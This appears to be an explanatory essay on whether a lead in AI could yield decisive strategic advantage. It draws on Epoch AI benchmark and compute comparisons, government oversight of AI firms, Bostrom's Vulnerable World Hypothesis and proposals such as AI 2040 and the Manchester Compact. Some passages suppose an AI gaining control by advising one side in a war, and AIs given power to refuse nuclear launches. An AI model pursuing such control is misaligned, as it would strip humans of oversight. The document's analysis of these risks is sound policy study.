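The Spanish conquests in the Americas are the usual example of a small group that did use its lead. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Fox cited both conquests as examples of a decisive strategic advantage and argued that an outcome that happened twice couldn't be a fluke.

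Others in Grace's group replied that the Spaniards had a great deal of help from local rebels, who joined them in large numbers, wrongly expecting to do well afterwards, and from European diseases, which killed many of their opponents. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall (2003) also stresses disease and the divisions among native peoples, along with steel weapons. The war in Mexico supports this. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men. By the time he took the city in 1521, smallpox had swept through it, and his native allies far outnumbered his own troops. Cortés had also more than doubled his force by winning over Spanish soldiers sent to arrest him, although Fox said that the Spaniards won without reinforcements.

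Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have allies too. It could, for example, advise one side in a war between human factions and be in charge by the time the war ended. He has a point, because Bostrom's definition covers advantages besides technology. But his reply doesn't deal with disease, which weakened the Spaniards' enemies without any effort or losses on the Spaniards' part.

The small groups also failed to keep what they had won. The Spanish crown took the government of Mexico away from Cortés within a few years, and in the 1540s it crushed a revolt in Peru led by Pizarro's brother. The lasting gains went to a state that already had ships, officials and money. A company that won a decisive lead in AI might likewise lose control of it to its own government.

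### How far ahead the leaders are now

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a gap in points can be roughly converted into months.

Among American companies, the gap is tiny. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, it scored 174, as Epoch AI (November 2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a five-point gain takes about four months at the average pace. But by November 17, about a week after the release, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

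Chinese companies are further behind. Epoch AI found that between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), the writer Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a performance gap of about 3 percent, the lowest on record. Even that gap would amount to more than four months of progress on Epoch's index, where 3 percent of the top score is about five points.

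The gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is another measure of how fast capabilities spread. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been eight points behind the best closed ones, which Epoch AI equates to four months. At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would equal nearly seven months, so the best models have probably improved faster than that this year. This fits Kokotajlo's corrected argument that a general speed-up shortens leads when they are measured in time. But in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a longer delay in cybersecurity, where the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

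All these figures come from models that outsiders can test. Companies release models at intervals, so a lead seems to jump when one side releases a model and then vanish when a rival responds. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* recommends comparing smooth trend lines fitted to each side's releases.

Smoothing doesn't account for models that companies haven't released. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reported that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computing by its third day. OpenAI canceled a release in September 2026 over safety concerns. A company's best model may therefore be well ahead of anything on a public ranking, though its rivals may have unreleased models too.

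A high score may also overstate how useful a model is. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### The lead in computing power

The American lead in computing power is larger and harder to copy. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the computing power of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers. Their estimate is equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early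 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

This compares two sites rather than two countries, and other comparisons give very different ratios. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares the total computing power of the chips the two companies produce. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) compares the two countries, as Wang did, as well as individual AI companies.

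| Comparison | American advantage |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and Huawei chip output (Somala and Bye) | about 25 times |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger (Cottier and Bye) | about 14 times |
| United States and China (Freedom Frequency, Parrack) | 7 to 9 times |
| A leading American AI company and a Chinese counterpart (Parrack) | about 3.5 times |

The last two rows matter most for the singleton question. Avi Parrack estimates that a company with 3.5 times the computing power would do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers can't split all their work into parallel tasks. That is close to the square root of 3.5. If research speed rose with the square root of computing power, America's entire ninefold advantage would make research only three times as fast, and no single company controls all of that computing power.

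Computing power also determines how many copies of an AI a country can run. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and the United States has 9, and each uses 0.5 units for research. China would have 0.5 units left and the United States 8.5, or 17 times as much. Parrack argues that this would give the United States far more AI workers for its economy and, if necessary, its military. He also warns that the United States could lose its lead in models overnight if China stole the American models or trained its own on their outputs.

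The United States thus leads China by several months in models and several years in computing power, but no American company has a comparable lead over the others. In Bostrom's example, a lead of more than three months at the start of the takeoff was enough. Judging by public figures, a country, but not a company, might have such a lead. To use the country's full advantage, someone would have to combine the resources of competing companies, and the government is the most obvious candidate.

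### Whether governments have taken control

Bostrom wrote in 2014 that a state that saw superintelligence coming would want to monitor the leading projects and would probably nationalize any on its own territory. A member of Grace's reading group added that taking over the most successful projects would be easier than banning all projects, since the successful ones hire well-known experts and attract attention.

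Monitoring of AI companies has begun in the United States. Cain (2026), in *China has subverted the AI race*, describes an August 2026 meeting where the White House and the largest American AI companies reviewed a framework that would give the government 30 days to test new models before the public sees them. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Both the framework and the accord are voluntary.

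The American government has also used compulsion. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which was briefly the most capable system in the world. According to Geoffrey Cain, an export-control order suspended access to it until July 1. Although the interruption was short, it showed that the government could shut off a leading company's best public model.

China is also asserting control. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne (October 2026) reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would restrict deploying some models overseas, but not foreigners' access to them through websites and apps. It exempts technology already released as open source.

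Neither the American measures nor the Chinese proposal amounts to nationalization. In the United States, Anthropic instead became a publicly traded company in November 2026, and its shares rose 17 percent on the first day, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. So far, then, half of Bostrom's forecast has come true. Nationalization could still follow, since he expected it only if governments believed that superintelligence was close. But governments may not need to nationalize AI companies, because being able to order a company to stop gives them much of the power that ownership would.

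That power is useful only if the government acts in time. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* suggests judging a route to domination partly by how long someone would need to control a superintelligence to complete it. A rogue employee might have a few hours, and the leaders of a military coup a few days. A 30-day review would be too slow in either case. The review also covers only models that a company plans to release, and a company that wanted to use a decisive lead would have good reason to keep its best model secret.

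## Whether dangerous technology requires an authority above states: the thought experiments

A lead in AI might let one power take control of the world, but people might also need a world authority for their own safety. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks whether civilization can survive its inventions without such an authority. No past disaster settles the question, so he relies mainly on thought experiments.

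Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

### Easy nukes

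In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, a piece of metal and some glass would have been enough.

In this story, Szilard can't persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them the secret. The American government could ban nuclear physics, but the physicists it dismissed would guess why, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. After the first cities blew up, governments could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide them. In Bostrom's optimistic version, cities are abandoned, there is no electricity, and people caught with forbidden materials are executed on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a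 bomb.

Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) adds that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices, so energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. The difficulty of making the material, which nobody arranged, protects the world.

### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually reach a point where the devastation of civilization is "extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough away from the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for the present order, and it has three features:

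- States can't watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even when more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes what they are doing.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are self-interested, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

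"Devastation" means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is now about 1.2 billion people and, as a share of the population, more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. Bostrom set the threshold well below extinction because he thinks even people who distrust surveillance or world government would accept them to prevent a disaster of this size. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

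### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by what makes them dangerous.

| Type | Example | Source of the danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | A few people want mass destruction and can cause it | Preventive policing, plus global governance if some states won't police |
| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking first | Global governance |
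| 2b | Worse global warming | Very many people gain from slightly harmful acts | Global governance, plus policing if the acts are hard to observe |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | Everyone underestimates a hidden risk | Neither |

In the "easy nukes" scenario, a tiny minority could cause catastrophic destruction. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million would be about 8,000 people, many times the number of cities with over a million inhabitants.

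Reducing the number of people willing to devastate civilization would help little. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and that devastation might take anywhere from 1 to 10,000 attackers, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving their number would prevent devastation only if it took more than 5,000 attackers, which has a probability of about 7.5 percent. Bostrom roughly estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk by 5 or 10 percent.

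Policing could stop the attackers who remain, but it would have to work everywhere. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others. Some Type-1 vulnerabilities therefore call for global governance too.

In "worse global warming", carbon dioxide heats the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. No single polluter does much damage, but each one gains by polluting. Governments could punish their own polluters after the fact, without watching everyone, but they would have to stop other countries from leaving emission cuts to them. Bostrom guesses that saving less than 1 percent of their income might tempt half the world's people to do something that is disastrous if enough people do it.

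In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment unexpectedly converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Bostrom stipulates that even well-coordinated decision-makers would have gone ahead because they believed the benefits outweighed the risks, so a world government could make the same mistake.

### Safe first strike and the race to superintelligence

"Safe first strike" bears most directly on the state system, because the danger comes from states themselves. In the Cold War, strategists widely believed that neither superpower could destroy the other's missile submarines in a first strike, so each side expected to be able to retaliate. Bostrom notes that they may have been wrong, and quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that for a time the United States knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. In Bostrom's thought experiment, submarines had always been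 easy to track, missile launches hard to detect, and warheads so fragile that one explosion would destroy others over a wide area. The side that struck first could then destroy the other and survive relatively unharmed. Even if both governments wanted peace, they might attack out of fear of each other.

Better policing at home wouldn't remove that fear. It might even make wars worse, since the bloodiest ones have depended on states that were good at taxing and conscripting their people. A world authority could order every state to disarm and send inspectors, and it might keep some nuclear weapons of its own in case anyone cheated. Bostrom calls the solution "trivial" once such an authority exists. But creating one would be hard, because states would have to disarm while they still feared attack. The Baruch Plan had already run into this difficulty.

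In a note, Bostrom gives the race to superintelligence as a possible real example of this type. A leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. Launching early would impose a risk of devastation on everyone, even though the developer would not intend that outcome. Bostrom illustrates this with the Manhattan Project. If its leaders had calculated a 1 percent chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

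That doesn't prove that only a world authority could stop such a race. Hendrycks and colleagues rely instead on each state's ability to sabotage the others' AI projects. In "safe first strike", deterrence fails because Bostrom assumes it does. Whether it would also fail in an AI race depends on how easily rivals could find and disable each other's datacenters, which can't be determined by a thought experiment.

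### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what extremely effective policing might look like. Everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI analyzes the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police or a drone.

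Bostrom writes that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of world GDP if it cost around $140 per person a year. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would have been about $1.08 trillion. That would have been about 1.2 percent of world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion), slightly above his figure, or about 0.8 percent of GDP adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries (over $130 trillion).

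The $140 is a bigger uncertainty, because Bostrom presents it as a price the system might reach, not as an estimate. It comes to 1.6 cents per hour of monitoring, which would have to pay for the device, data, AI and officers. An average of $140 would also be harder for poor countries to afford. In a country with an income of $1,000 per person, it would take 14 percent of that income. Richer countries would probably have to pay for the poorest ones, since a gap in monitoring anywhere could defeat the purpose.

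### What Bostrom concludes

Bostrom concludes that the possibility of a black ball is a reason to strengthen preventive policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. He does not judge whether either would be good overall, because that depends on considerations outside his paper.

The governance he has in mind is also limited to the gravest problems. It would need to prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction and control potential black balls, but not make states cooperate on anything else. Under the hypothesis, it wouldn't have to be legitimate, and one superpower could in theory provide it if that state were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone in an emergency.

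The authority Bostrom describes falls short of a full singleton, which could control taxation and territory and prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could leave taxes, borders and most laws to states, and might do nothing until an emergency came. But it would have to be able to overrule a great power on a matter of vital security, or it would fail in the cases it was meant for. The state system has no such authority, so creating one would end that system in at least this respect.

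Bostrom argues that waiting for a black ball to appear before building these institutions would be risky. Countries can take decades to reach an agreement, while someone might publish a recipe for mass destruction with only hours or days of warning. Decades of nuclear danger brought only limited disarmament, although he acknowledges that the Montreal Protocol succeeded in protecting the ozone layer.

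The nuclear example also weakens his earlier argument that growing demand for coordination might produce a singleton. If the threat of nuclear war wasn't enough to make states accept a common authority, their need for one is weak evidence that they will create it.

### The objections

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post about a draft of Bostrom's paper, Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable to small groups. He had not yet seen a data series that showed this for guns, germs, hacking or anything else, though many people say it is happening. He quotes Anders Sandberg, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, who had looked for a strong trend in the damage small actors can do and had not found one.

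Bostrom could reply that a black ball would break any trend, as the atomic bomb did. The lack of a trend should still make "easy nukes" seem less likely, though AI might change that. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI hackers and virologists to make catastrophic attacks easier, but this is a forecast, and Hanson asked for data. Hanson's objection also doesn't weaken the "safe first strike" scenario. Sandberg found that the deadliness of weapons had grown faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, and the heaviest weapons need large support teams, which states can provide.

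Hanson also warns against basing policy on extreme and unlikely cases. Some unlikely disasters call for more governance and others for less, and he thinks it may be very hard to weigh them. He objects that Bostrom looks for new benefits of strong governance but says almost nothing about its dangers, which Bostrom considers already well known. Bostrom admits the omission and says it doesn't mean he thinks the dangers are slight. That is a fair answer as long as nobody treats his paper by itself as a case for world government.

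Nielsen is more sympathetic. He says that taking the hypothesis seriously has made him doubt his lifelong belief in open, aggressive basic research. But he also proposes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", in which it is extremely unlikely that any technology will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even under the present order. He sees a range of positions between the two. He adds that an invention's danger depends on circumstances as well as on the laws of physics. Whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems, so better vaccines could make the world less vulnerable without surveillance.

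Nielsen would like markets and liberal institutions to reward protective technology, perhaps with a tax on AI companies for the harm they cause, though he doesn't claim to know how to do this in general. Bostrom also favors developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. He thinks this can gain time but won't be enough if destruction is still easier than defense once technology is fully developed. A tax on companies also wouldn't stop a government that feared a first strike.

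The most serious objection, which Maxwell Tabarrok stresses in his 2022 essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, is that a world authority could itself be catastrophic. Bostrom grants much of this, writing that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. In a note, he imagines rulers with AI police to crush revolts and robots to do the work, who would therefore have two fewer reasons not to kill their own people.

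Bostrom offers two replies. First, a surveillance system could require several independent parties to approve its use and show each party only what it needed to see. Second, a system built carefully in calm times might prevent people from building a worse one in a panic. The first reply works better for surveillance within a country than for a world authority. Independent parties are a safeguard only if nobody can overrule them, and the world authority Bostrom describes would have to be able to overrule any state.

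The choice then depends on how likely and how bad each danger is. Suppose a world authority would cut the chance of devastation from 20 percent to 5 percent, but add a 5 percent chance of permanent tyranny. It would be worth having only if permanent tyranny were less than three times as bad as devastation. That condition is hard to meet because Bostrom sets a low threshold for devastation, the loss of 15 percent of the population, and civilization might recover from that but not from a permanent tyranny. He gives no probabilities, so we can't tell from his argument which danger is greater.

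### Proposals that keep states in place

Bostrom's 2025 plan for open global investment in AGI would not create any authority above states. He calls it "basically the status quo" and doesn't claim much confidence in it. In one version, a single American company sells shares worldwide, with a limit of perhaps 20 percent for any one country. The American government promises not to nationalize the company. Some of the company's datacenters are in other countries, which could seize them if the United States broke its promise.

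Bostrom argues that this would spread the gains more widely than a national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. An American project that all Americans owned equally would score about 0.96 worldwide, while he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. The difference is modest, but a foreign government that owned shares would also have less reason to race or sabotage the project.

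It would still be free to race, and Bostrom thinks rivals such as China might build their own AGI even if they had invested heavily in the American company. The single-company version could even increase the danger of domination, because governments would help the company get far ahead by subsidizing it and holding back its competitors. In *Superintelligence*, he thought that kind of lead could become decisive. He does not choose between one company and several, and he intends the plan mainly for the period before full superintelligence.

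The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose members include Kokotajlo, wants to slow the race down. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the scenario, says the two countries would take joint control of the supply of AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips and move them to datacenters that both could inspect. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities together. Other countries would share the benefits but have almost no voting power.

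The deal would have to prevent economic domination as well as secret AI projects. If two economies started equal and one grew by 150 percent a year while the other grew by 100 percent, the first would be nine times as large as the second after ten years. The two powers would therefore confine AI-driven growth to zones that all parties could monitor.

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedures for making joint decisions. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal collapsed, the resulting race would be much faster and more dangerous than if there had been no deal. Kokotajlo himself told Axios in *First look* that he doubts governments will listen, but he thinks it is still worth recommending what would be good.

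Even if the plan succeeded, states would stay fully in charge only for a while. Around 2040, once people were very certain that the AIs shared human values, they would give the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents would still make policy, but the AIs would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse to launch them. Each country would lose the right to decide when to use force, as countries do in Wendt's world state. If the AIs acted together, they would be very close to a singleton.

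Britain's proposal would require much less of states. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out a "Manchester Compact", which Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree on during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Its four aims are for people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, for developers to disclose risks and report incidents quickly, for independent experts to check developers' work, and for AI to serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

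The announcement mentions no penalties for countries that refuse to join or break their commitments, so the compact would not provide the reliable enforcement that Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world would need. Britain also plans to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Even willing governments might struggle to meet the first aim. Britain's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026). Burnham's central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI, which would rule out the transfer of power that the AI Futures Project recommends for 2040.
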